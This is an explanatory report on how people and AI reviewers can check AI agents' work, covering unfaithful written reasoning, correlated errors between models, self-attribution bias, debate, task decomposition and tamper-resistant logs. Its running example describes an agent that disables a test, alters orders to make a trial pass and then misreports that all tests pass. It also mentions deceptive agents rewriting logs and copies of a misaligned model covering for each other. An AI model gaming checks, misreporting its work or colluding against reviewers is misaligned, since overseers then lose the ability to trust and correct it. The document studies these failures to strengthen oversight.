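### What an agent's written reasoning leaves out

Some of the evidence about the agents' motives came from their chain of thought, the text they wrote before acting. Mother Jones quotes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then went along with an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. Such text may not accurately record how the agent decided, though it is easy to read it that way.

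An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable record of why it acted. The reasoning can affect what the agent does, because a language model uses the words it has already written when it calculates the next one. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its choice, and it can also write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that the user may not see all the reasoning the model wrote.

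Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the result. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported unfaithful explanations in *Language models don't always say what they think*, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a later paper on models trained to reason at length, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

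One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded just as confident in those cases.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the refund agent had written that filling in the blanks would get the trial past the crash, an approver would have had a good reason to refuse. Incriminating text is stronger evidence than innocent text, because a model has many ways to write something harmless and few reasons to write down a damaging motive it doesn't have. So an approver can reasonably act on a bad sign in the reasoning, but shouldn't approve an action just because the reasoning contains no bad signs.

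To find out what drove an action, an investigator may need to experiment on the model as well as read its output. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before its investigation that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. With that access, an investigator could rerun the refund agent 20 times from just before action 46, with the same history except for the crash. If the agent nearly always left the old orders alone, the crash probably led it to alter them in the original run, even if it gave a different reason in the log.

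## Can a second AI model supply the independent check?

In the refund example, an AI reviewer could read all 2,500 lines of the log and run the disabled test, which a busy approver can't do, and a company could afford this for every change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models reviewed code changes. The median review took less than a minute at every setting, and the average cost ranged from a quarter of a cent to 12 cents. In 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, the reviewer supported its objection with a specific failing input or the result of a command.

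AI reviewers may also check material that human reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist noted that, unlike the human reviewers, the AI had found the paper's code online and identified problems in the analysis.

A second model can therefore have plenty of time and context. Whether it has an independent view is less clear, because the maker is also a model, and perhaps the same one. A company can arrange the review in at least four ways:

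| Arrangement | In the refund example | What could still mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | The agent finishes the repair and then checks its own work | Everything it has already written, and any mistake the model tends to make |
| Same model, fresh session | A new copy of the model reads the diff and the self-report | The agent's account, and any mistake the model tends to make |
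| Different model | Another company's model reads the diff and the self-report | The agent's account, and mistakes common to both models |
| Different model, different evidence | Another company's model runs the new code on an untouched copy of the live orders | Mistakes common to both models in reading the result |

Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations on GitHub in which one agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the author and the reviewer were the same agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that records like these can't show how often the reviewer repeated the author's mistakes, because they don't list the actual defects.

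### When a model reviews its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how models judge actions they have just taken. They asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk. In some trials, the action appeared in a new conversation as text from the user. In others, it appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model rated it in the same response that produced it.

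In one test, models wrote bug fixes and rated them from 0 to 10. When they rated the fixes in a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a broken one in about 99% of random pairs. When they gave the rating in the same response as the fix, the figure fell to 89%, mostly because broken fixes got higher ratings. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project.

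Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias came from the code's position in the conversation, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. The bias was much weaker when the code came from another model or a person, so a company that tests its reviewer model on such code may overestimate how well the model will review code it wrote itself. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, whose models were among those tested.

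A fresh session removes this bias but may leave another, self-preference, in which a model favours its own output. Khullar and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this to preferring it. They also cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who traced the preference to familiarity, because models find their own text predictable and give predictable text higher scores. Some self-preference is reasonable, since a strong model's own answer may be the best.

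A second model may not provide an independent check if it is similar to the first. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers. Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher scores even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would make the same mistake will mark it as correct.

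### Two models on 100 tasks

Suppose that two models each get 20 of 100 tasks wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about four tasks (20% of 20). Suppose that both are in fact wrong on 12:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only model A wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only model B wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

Goel and colleagues build on error consistency, which has the same formula as kappa but counts the tasks that both models get right or both get wrong. Here the observed share is 84% and the share expected by chance is 68%, so error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

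Suppose model A makes the changes and model B checks them. If B fails to spot an error wherever it would have made one itself, it misses 12 of A's 20 errors. In the formula for uncaught errors, m is then 60%, even though B gets only 20% of all tasks wrong. Checking is sometimes easier than making the change, for example when the checker can run the code and see it crash.

Comparing two models' answers can also reveal a problem when both are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' wrong answers match. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

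Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a stricter measure that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because any capable model would choose a tempting wrong option or be marked wrong by a mistake in the answer key. But an approver has the same problem if the agent's task contains a tempting mistake.

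Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, a second model would also be wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong.

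Choosing a checker from a different developer didn't help much in this test. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A company using an agent may therefore have to choose between a capable checker that tends to make the same errors as the agent and a more independent one that makes many errors of its own.

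Adding models brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

Models also make the same mistakes as each other outside software. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two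 people may be more independent of each other than two models.

### A different model or different evidence

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several of these arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in the original session or a fresh one, and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them too.

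A fresh session made little difference to Claude's reviews. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as the fresh Claude, scored 32.1%, but that wasn't significantly higher either. Asking Claude to repeat its review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

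One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining two models. The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65.

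These results need confirmation. Software scored the reviews by comparing them with a Korean answer key, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that comparison were in English, so the software may have scored Claude too low. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output.

A different model can't help much if neither model has the necessary information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment with five functions that each broke a professional convention. One applied a flat tax rate where the rules require brackets, and an AI reviewer could detect this from the arithmetic. Another used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. All five reviews of it raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Detection rates for the five functions ranged from 0% to 100%, and the range was just as wide when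 the experiment used four models from three families.

In the refund example, any competent model would discover the crash by running the new code on an untouched copy of the live orders, even if the same model wrote the code. Different evidence would help more here than a different model, but the evidence has to be relevant. In Song's experiment, showing GPT-5.4 the original request barely changed its score.

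Companies that use AI to check letters to customers also face the problem of missing context. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), general-purpose AI judges see the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes a scoring guide or a reference answer. A judge that sees only a customer's question and the reply can't tell whether the reply breaks the company's refund policy.

### Claude models and plausible but wrong patches

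In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 patches, or small code changes, that various AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a tool for building websites. All of the patches had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed a stricter set of tests and as correct if it passed both sets. After the reviews, they rechecked every label and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

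Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at three effort settings. They had the original problem report, the code, and tools to run tests, but no messages from the agent that wrote the patch. The figures below count a few unreadable verdicts as rejections:

| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
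|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
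| Haiku, high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, as in the benchmark's Django entries, about one in 11 of the patches Opus accepted at medium effort would be wrong. That is a useful reduction, but a company couldn't rely on the model's review alone for important changes.

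The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests, because some patches counted as wrong may be correct. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each problem report required what the failing test checked. It judged that the report did for six of the 55 patches and did not for 32. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted only one of those six, but six patches are too few to estimate a detection rate.

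Opus had also seen many of the official fixes in training, and could reproduce two-thirds of their new lines from the problem reports alone. This didn't seem to help its reviews, which accepted 71% of wrong patches when they drew on memory of the official fix and 46% when they didn't. Opus may have accepted wrong patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

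Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that puts an AI review before every code upload, and Zhang is a member of the same organisation. Shen also paid for the experiments. However, the finding that no setting is a strong safeguard does not obviously promote the product. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for Opus but not for the smaller models. An AI agent running Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper, so the study depends partly on a model's assessment of its own reviews.

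### AI and human reviewers on known bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tested AI reviewers on bugs in GitHub pull requests. People had caught some of these bugs before the merge and others only afterwards. The top five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later.

The 64.2% result is strong evidence for AI review because those bugs had passed whatever human checks the changes received. But the comparison includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and an approver might have to read and dismiss several of the five findings to reach the one that matters.

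Detection rates were lower in other tests. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) covers 584 pull requests with known defects, and the strongest systems found about a third of the defects. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects and found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Searching a whole project is harder than examining one change, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

*PROBE* also found that people and models tend to notice different problems. A panel of AI judges deemed most of the agents' other findings real bugs, but these were more often local faults, such as wrong arithmetic. The bugs that maintainers fixed more often involved incomplete handling of inputs or errors in the parts of the software that other programs use. A company would probably catch more problems by using both people and models than by replacing one with the other.

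AI review can be worthwhile without being fully independent. Many changes get only a glance from a person, or no review at all, and a reviewer that catches half of the remaining faults for ten cents clearly improves on that. AI review becomes riskier when a company uses it to justify removing the human check, because no person then reviews the faults that both models miss. Sabotage is another concern. Khullar and colleagues cite research on whether copies of a misaligned model could cover for each other. If they did, a second copy would offer little protection.

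### Reading the AI reviewer's verdict

A person who reads an AI review can add knowledge that isn't in the code, such as what the customer wanted, and can decide whether a problem matters. Shen and colleagues found that 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch had described the defect in their comments. An approver could stop such a change if they read the comments instead of seeing only "pass".

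Suppose a company receives 1,000 patches, 167 of them wrong, and Opus reviews them at medium effort with the error rates above. It would reject 88 wrong patches and 48 correct ones. A person could check those 136 rejections in a reasonable time, but if they checked nothing else, they would miss the 79 wrong patches among the 864 that Opus passed.

The approver also gets only a summary of the second AI's check, just as they got only a summary of the agent's work. One scientist in the study of journal papers wrote that an AI reviewer seemed right, but that they couldn't be certain because they hadn't gone through all the code. Another used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's claim.

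AI explanations do save people time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined warnings from software that scans code for bugs. AI explanations cut the time reviewers needed to check a warning from ten minutes to about three. The time saving alone doesn't show that reviewers judged the warnings better, because Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers.

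AI reviews also add to what people have to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey in which developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, since more than 85% of the conversations AI reviewers started ended after the first comment.

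Approvers can check a rejection more easily than a pass. If the AI reviewer reports that refunds crash on a particular old order, the approver can run that one case without trusting the rest of the review. A pass gives them no case to run, so they have to know what the reviewer examined and whether it had the evidence to find a fault.

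## Can any human be a peer to the agent?

An approver with the full log, enough time and no AI summary might still be unable to judge the agent's work. Philosophers who study disagreement call someone who could judge it an epistemic peer. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in intelligence, thoughtfulness, freedom from bias and similar virtues. Adam Elga instead counts someone as your peer if you think that, when the two of you disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken.

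Few approvers would pass Kelly's test. They have usually seen less of the evidence than the agent, they may know less about the subject, and the agent works too fast for them to catch up. But neither test covers everything dual control requires, because two peers may both have relied on the same misleading document. A company also has to check whether the approver's judgement is independent.

In another respect, dual control requires much less than a peer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 100 of 10,000 actions wrong, and that an approver who judges each action independently gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The approver catches 95 of the 100 wrong actions and objects to 495 good ones. The agent is right in 84% of these disagreements, so the approver isn't its peer by Elga's test. The check still stops 95% of the errors, provided that somebody looks into all 590 objections.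 If the company instead sides with the agent in every disagreement because the agent is usually right, the check stops none of the errors.

This gets harder as agents improve. If the agent made only 10 errors in 10,000 actions, the same approver would be wrong in about 98% of disagreements, and a manager would be tempted to ignore the approver.

### When checking is easier than making

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes. The checker confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits one to nine. They also confirm that the printed clues haven't changed, because a solver who altered one could produce a valid grid for a different puzzle. They don't need to know how the solver did it, or be able to solve the puzzle themselves.

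Some agent work is easy to check. If an agent reports that a particular order crashes the checkout page, a developer can try that order. Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to check. To confirm that a sudoku has only one solution, a checker has to rule out all the others, and to confirm that nothing else in the shop's code relies on `None`, a reviewer has to search as widely as the agent should have.

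A result that looks correct may also not be enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Scientists need to know the method was sound before they rely on a result, so they have to check some of the work behind it. The laboratory's team has an advantage over most approvers because it writes the tasks and the success criteria in advance.

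### Two papers graded by people who had studied the same questions

Open-ended research is hard for a human to check because it has no answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who came unusually close to being the agent's peers. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a further budget for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

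Both authors rejected the agents' work. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents managed the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but based their conclusions on small or artificial datasets.

One question was how to detect when a prediction model has become less accurate because new data differ from the data it was trained on. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". A careful outsider might have noticed that too, since the agent ruled out all such signals after testing only a few.

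Other objections depended on what Nguyen already knew. He had worked with these signals and knew that they fail, so he learned little from the negative result. He recognised the agent's alternative detection method as either a copy of one published method or a fragment of another. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. A reviewer without his background could have thought the method was new and the comparison fair.

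The second question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent's models did not show the harmful behaviour the agent was testing for. The reviewer, David Africa, knew that this behaviour is hard to produce and attributed the result mostly to the agent's small, homemade training sets. Someone without that experience might have mistaken the failure for a finding about personality traits.

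Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

The study gives limited support to the view that people can judge work they didn't do. Both papers were poor, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one, especially one that took a different approach from their own. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents openly reported weak results, so the reviewers didn't have to uncover deception. Newer models may do better, although a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

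The reviewers were also close to being peers only in judging the finished paper. Other members of the team read the logs and found that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's repository. A reviewer could not learn that from a research paper. Someone well qualified to judge a result may know nothing about the actions that produced it, and an approver often has to consent to those actions.

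### 722 mathematics manuscripts

The agents in that study fell short of the people who reviewed them. In mathematics, a more recent model has produced work that experts struggle to follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript took a 40-hour week to read, one expert would need almost 14 years to read all 722.

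Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone yet. One of them, if correct, settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, told him that this proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. She has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her, so hardly anyone is better placed to judge the proof.

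Aaronson was nevertheless fairly sure that the proof was right, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes out every step of a proof so that a computer can check whether each one follows from the rules. The computer doesn't need to understand why the proof works, any more than the sudoku checker does.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, based on the repository, that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The others need expert readers, who soon found problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that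 stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

A developer's confidence in its model's work is a poor substitute for expert review. In February, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company was confident in one of the attempts until experts judged it incorrect.

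When a computer checks a Lean proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem that was announced. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. For one step, the Lean code makes stronger assumptions than the written proof, so the computer checked a weaker claim than the one a reader sees. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A mathematician who studies the written proof is therefore not studying exactly what the computer checked.

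A later OpenAI result received a more thorough independent check. On 26 October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version is about a million lines. Five physicists checked that the Lean theorem matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

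Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier research on which the proof rests.

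The physicists couldn't match the model at producing the proof, or fully follow it, but they didn't need to. They knew what the theorem had to state, and a computer could check the proof. This is the strongest example of humans checking work they couldn't do themselves, but it depends on an exact definition of success. A shop would find it very hard to write one for its refund system, and no company could write one for a tactful letter to a customer.

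### Context or independence

The physicists saw the Yang–Mills proof before anyone else because OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI's advisory panel on mathematics recommended against arrangements like this. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel warned that a company could select reviewers in a biased way or use their reputations to its advantage. On 25 November, the physicists released the rest of the material they held, marked as unassessed. Their technical findings may be sound, but the episode shows that an AI's maker can influence a check just by deciding who gets the evidence.

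Ordinary companies face a similar problem. The developer who steered the agent has the context but also wants to finish the job, and may not want to find that their own instructions caused the fault. A colleague has less at stake but lacks the context. They can get it quickly by reading the agent's account, which makes them somewhat less independent, or slowly by going through the code and the original request.

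A reviewer may have to redo the agent's work to catch up completely. Nguyen and Africa knew so much about the agents' questions because they had spent months answering the same ones. Those months also gave them a stake, since a researcher may prefer their own approach. Africa thought the agent had missed the point of his paper, but he marked this as a comment he would leave out of a real review.

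The formula for uncaught errors, c + (1 − c)m, can show how context and independence trade off. The numbers here are invented:

| Checker | Adopts the agent's view (c) | Misses errors when judging (m) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who steered the agent | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Colleague who reads only the pull request | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| Colleague who also spends two hours with the request and the code | 10% | 25% | 33% |

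The third checker knows less than the developer but catches more errors, so a company may gain more by giving an independent colleague time to check than by looking for someone with equal knowledge. It could also use both. If the first two checkers missed errors independently, only 25% of errors would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

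### Debate between models

When no suitable expert is available, the reviewer may know less than the agent about nearly everything that matters. A less capable reviewer can also reject good work. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release, and the model called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". This response alone doesn't show whether the result is wrong or the older model couldn't follow it.

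*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help a weaker judge. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. Each debater attacks the weakest claim in the other's case, so the argument should narrow to a point small enough for the judge to check. In the refund example, one debater would argue that the trial on staging shows the new code works. The other would answer that the code crashed until the agent altered 340 orders. The approver could then settle the dispute by reading a few lines of the log instead of 2,500.

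In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge with limited time can decide. Working alone, the judge can check answers that come with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can also settle questions that may have no short proof, such as who wins a complicated board game. Real debaters aren't perfect, so researchers have had to test how much of this benefit remains in practice.

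Many of the tests use questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of opposing arguments didn't make people more accurate. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time when people debated each other over several rounds, compared with 74% when the judges heard from one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

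In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate the answers to questions about stories. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% after a debate, and weaker AI models' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on either debater's honesty.

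These judges hadn't read the story, but they could have understood it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks the results were mixed. Debate might therefore help an approver who hasn't read the log more than one who has read it but doesn't understand the code.

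Debate can also fail when the false argument is long. A dishonest debater presents a case with many steps, and the honest one knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Yet the honest debater has no particular step to attack, and a judge who examines any one step will probably find it sound. Debate between two copies of the same model is also weak because neither will point out an error that both make.

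### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A company can also divide a task into parts that a weaker judge can check one at a time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each stage, people only had to compare a summary with the short text it was based on.

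The method produced sensible summaries of entire books, and people could train the model without reading the books. But when people who had read the books rated the summaries, only about 5% matched the average quality of human-written ones. The model's summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. A remark in chapter 2 may look trivial until chapter 30, and a person checking only the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to keep it.

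The same weakness appears in the refund example. If one checker judged the disabled test and another judged the altered staging orders, both might miss the danger to live refunds. A company that splits up the review still needs a person or a program to check how the parts fit together.

Lean checks every step of a proof and also whether each step can validly use the ones before it. People who divide up a review have to make the second check themselves, and it is easy to skip. A reader of either of the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error could have checked every line of it, accepted the faulty construction, and found nothing wrong.

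## What gives the approver evidence the agent did not write?

An approver who couldn't have done the agent's work can still check some of the agent's claims if the evidence comes from another source. In the refund example, the agent reported that all payment tests pass and that the new code works on the orders in staging. The shop could check both claims against records that other software keeps, and it would find a problem with each.

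### A log the agent can't change

The log is a good place to start because it is written by the software that runs the agent, not by the agent. But if that software saves the log in a folder the agent can edit, a careless clean-up command could delete it, and a deceptive agent could rewrite it. It is safer to send each entry to another machine as soon as the action happens, through an account that can add entries but not alter them.

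In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. She notes that a warning in an agent's prompt doesn't reduce what the agent can do. Telling an agent to leave a log alone therefore protects the log much less than withholding the password does.

A log also records only what passes through the software that keeps it. If the refund agent had altered the 340 orders by running a script called `tidy_orders.py`, the log might show the script's name but not what the script changed. Many databases can keep their own record of changes, and the shop would need that record too.

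Logs like these are easy to produce, but they may contain customers' details and passwords, so someone has to protect them and decide who can read them. They give the approver context only if somebody reads them, and few approvers will read 2,500 lines.

### Matching "all payment tests pass" to a test run

Software can do much of the work of reading the log by linking each claim in the self-report to the logged action that supports it. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and these need a link to the action that verified the outcome. The two researchers suggest that an approval screen could flag any outcome claim without such a link.

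Suppose the shop had 48 payment tests before the agent started. The software could check the refund agent's claim like this:

1. Work out what the claim covers. Here, it means that all 48 tests pass on the code in the pull request.
2. Find the last test command in the log and confirm that it ran the whole set of payment tests, not just one file.
3. Read the command's exit status, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means that nothing failed, and the agent's last run returned zero.
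4. Count the tests that ran. The output says "47 passed, 1 skipped", because test software doesn't usually treat a skipped test as a failure.
5. Compare the code that the agent tested with the code it submitted. The software can calculate a hash, a short string that changes if the files change, at the time of the test and again when the pull request arrives. If the two hashes differ, the test result may not apply to the submitted code.
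6. Compare the test files with the versions from before the agent started. This leads to the line that switched off the second test.

The approver would then see "47 of 48 tests ran, one disabled at action 38" beside the claim.

The exit status alone would have made the claim look true. It can also mislead when an agent shortens the test output by passing it through a second program, because the log may record the second program's exit status. Wang and colleagues found agents that gave a tool a made-up placeholder, such as a dummy access key, and the tool still reported success.

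Jarmak ties each test result to the version of the work, the version of the test and the environment the test ran in. The refund agent changed both the tests and the environment. A real successful trial supports its other claim, that the new code works on the staging orders. A link to that trial would reassure the approver unless it also showed that the orders had changed after the previous trial failed.

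A company has to build these links for each kind of claim, which is easiest for standard claims like test results. A language model could match a wider range of claims, but the one that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested was much too lenient. Links also don't help when the agent leaves something out, because there is no claim to link.

### Assumptions and searches that found nothing

An approver may also need to know the agent's assumptions. In the delivery example, the agent assumed that only collected orders have no delivery charge. Someone who knows the shop could correct this immediately, but the assumption isn't in the diff.

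A list of assumptions gives the approver more context, but the agent has to write it, so the list is not independent evidence and may omit the assumption that matters. In the small display experiment, people were relatively good at spotting wrong answers when they had such a list, but the researchers had prepared the lists by hand.

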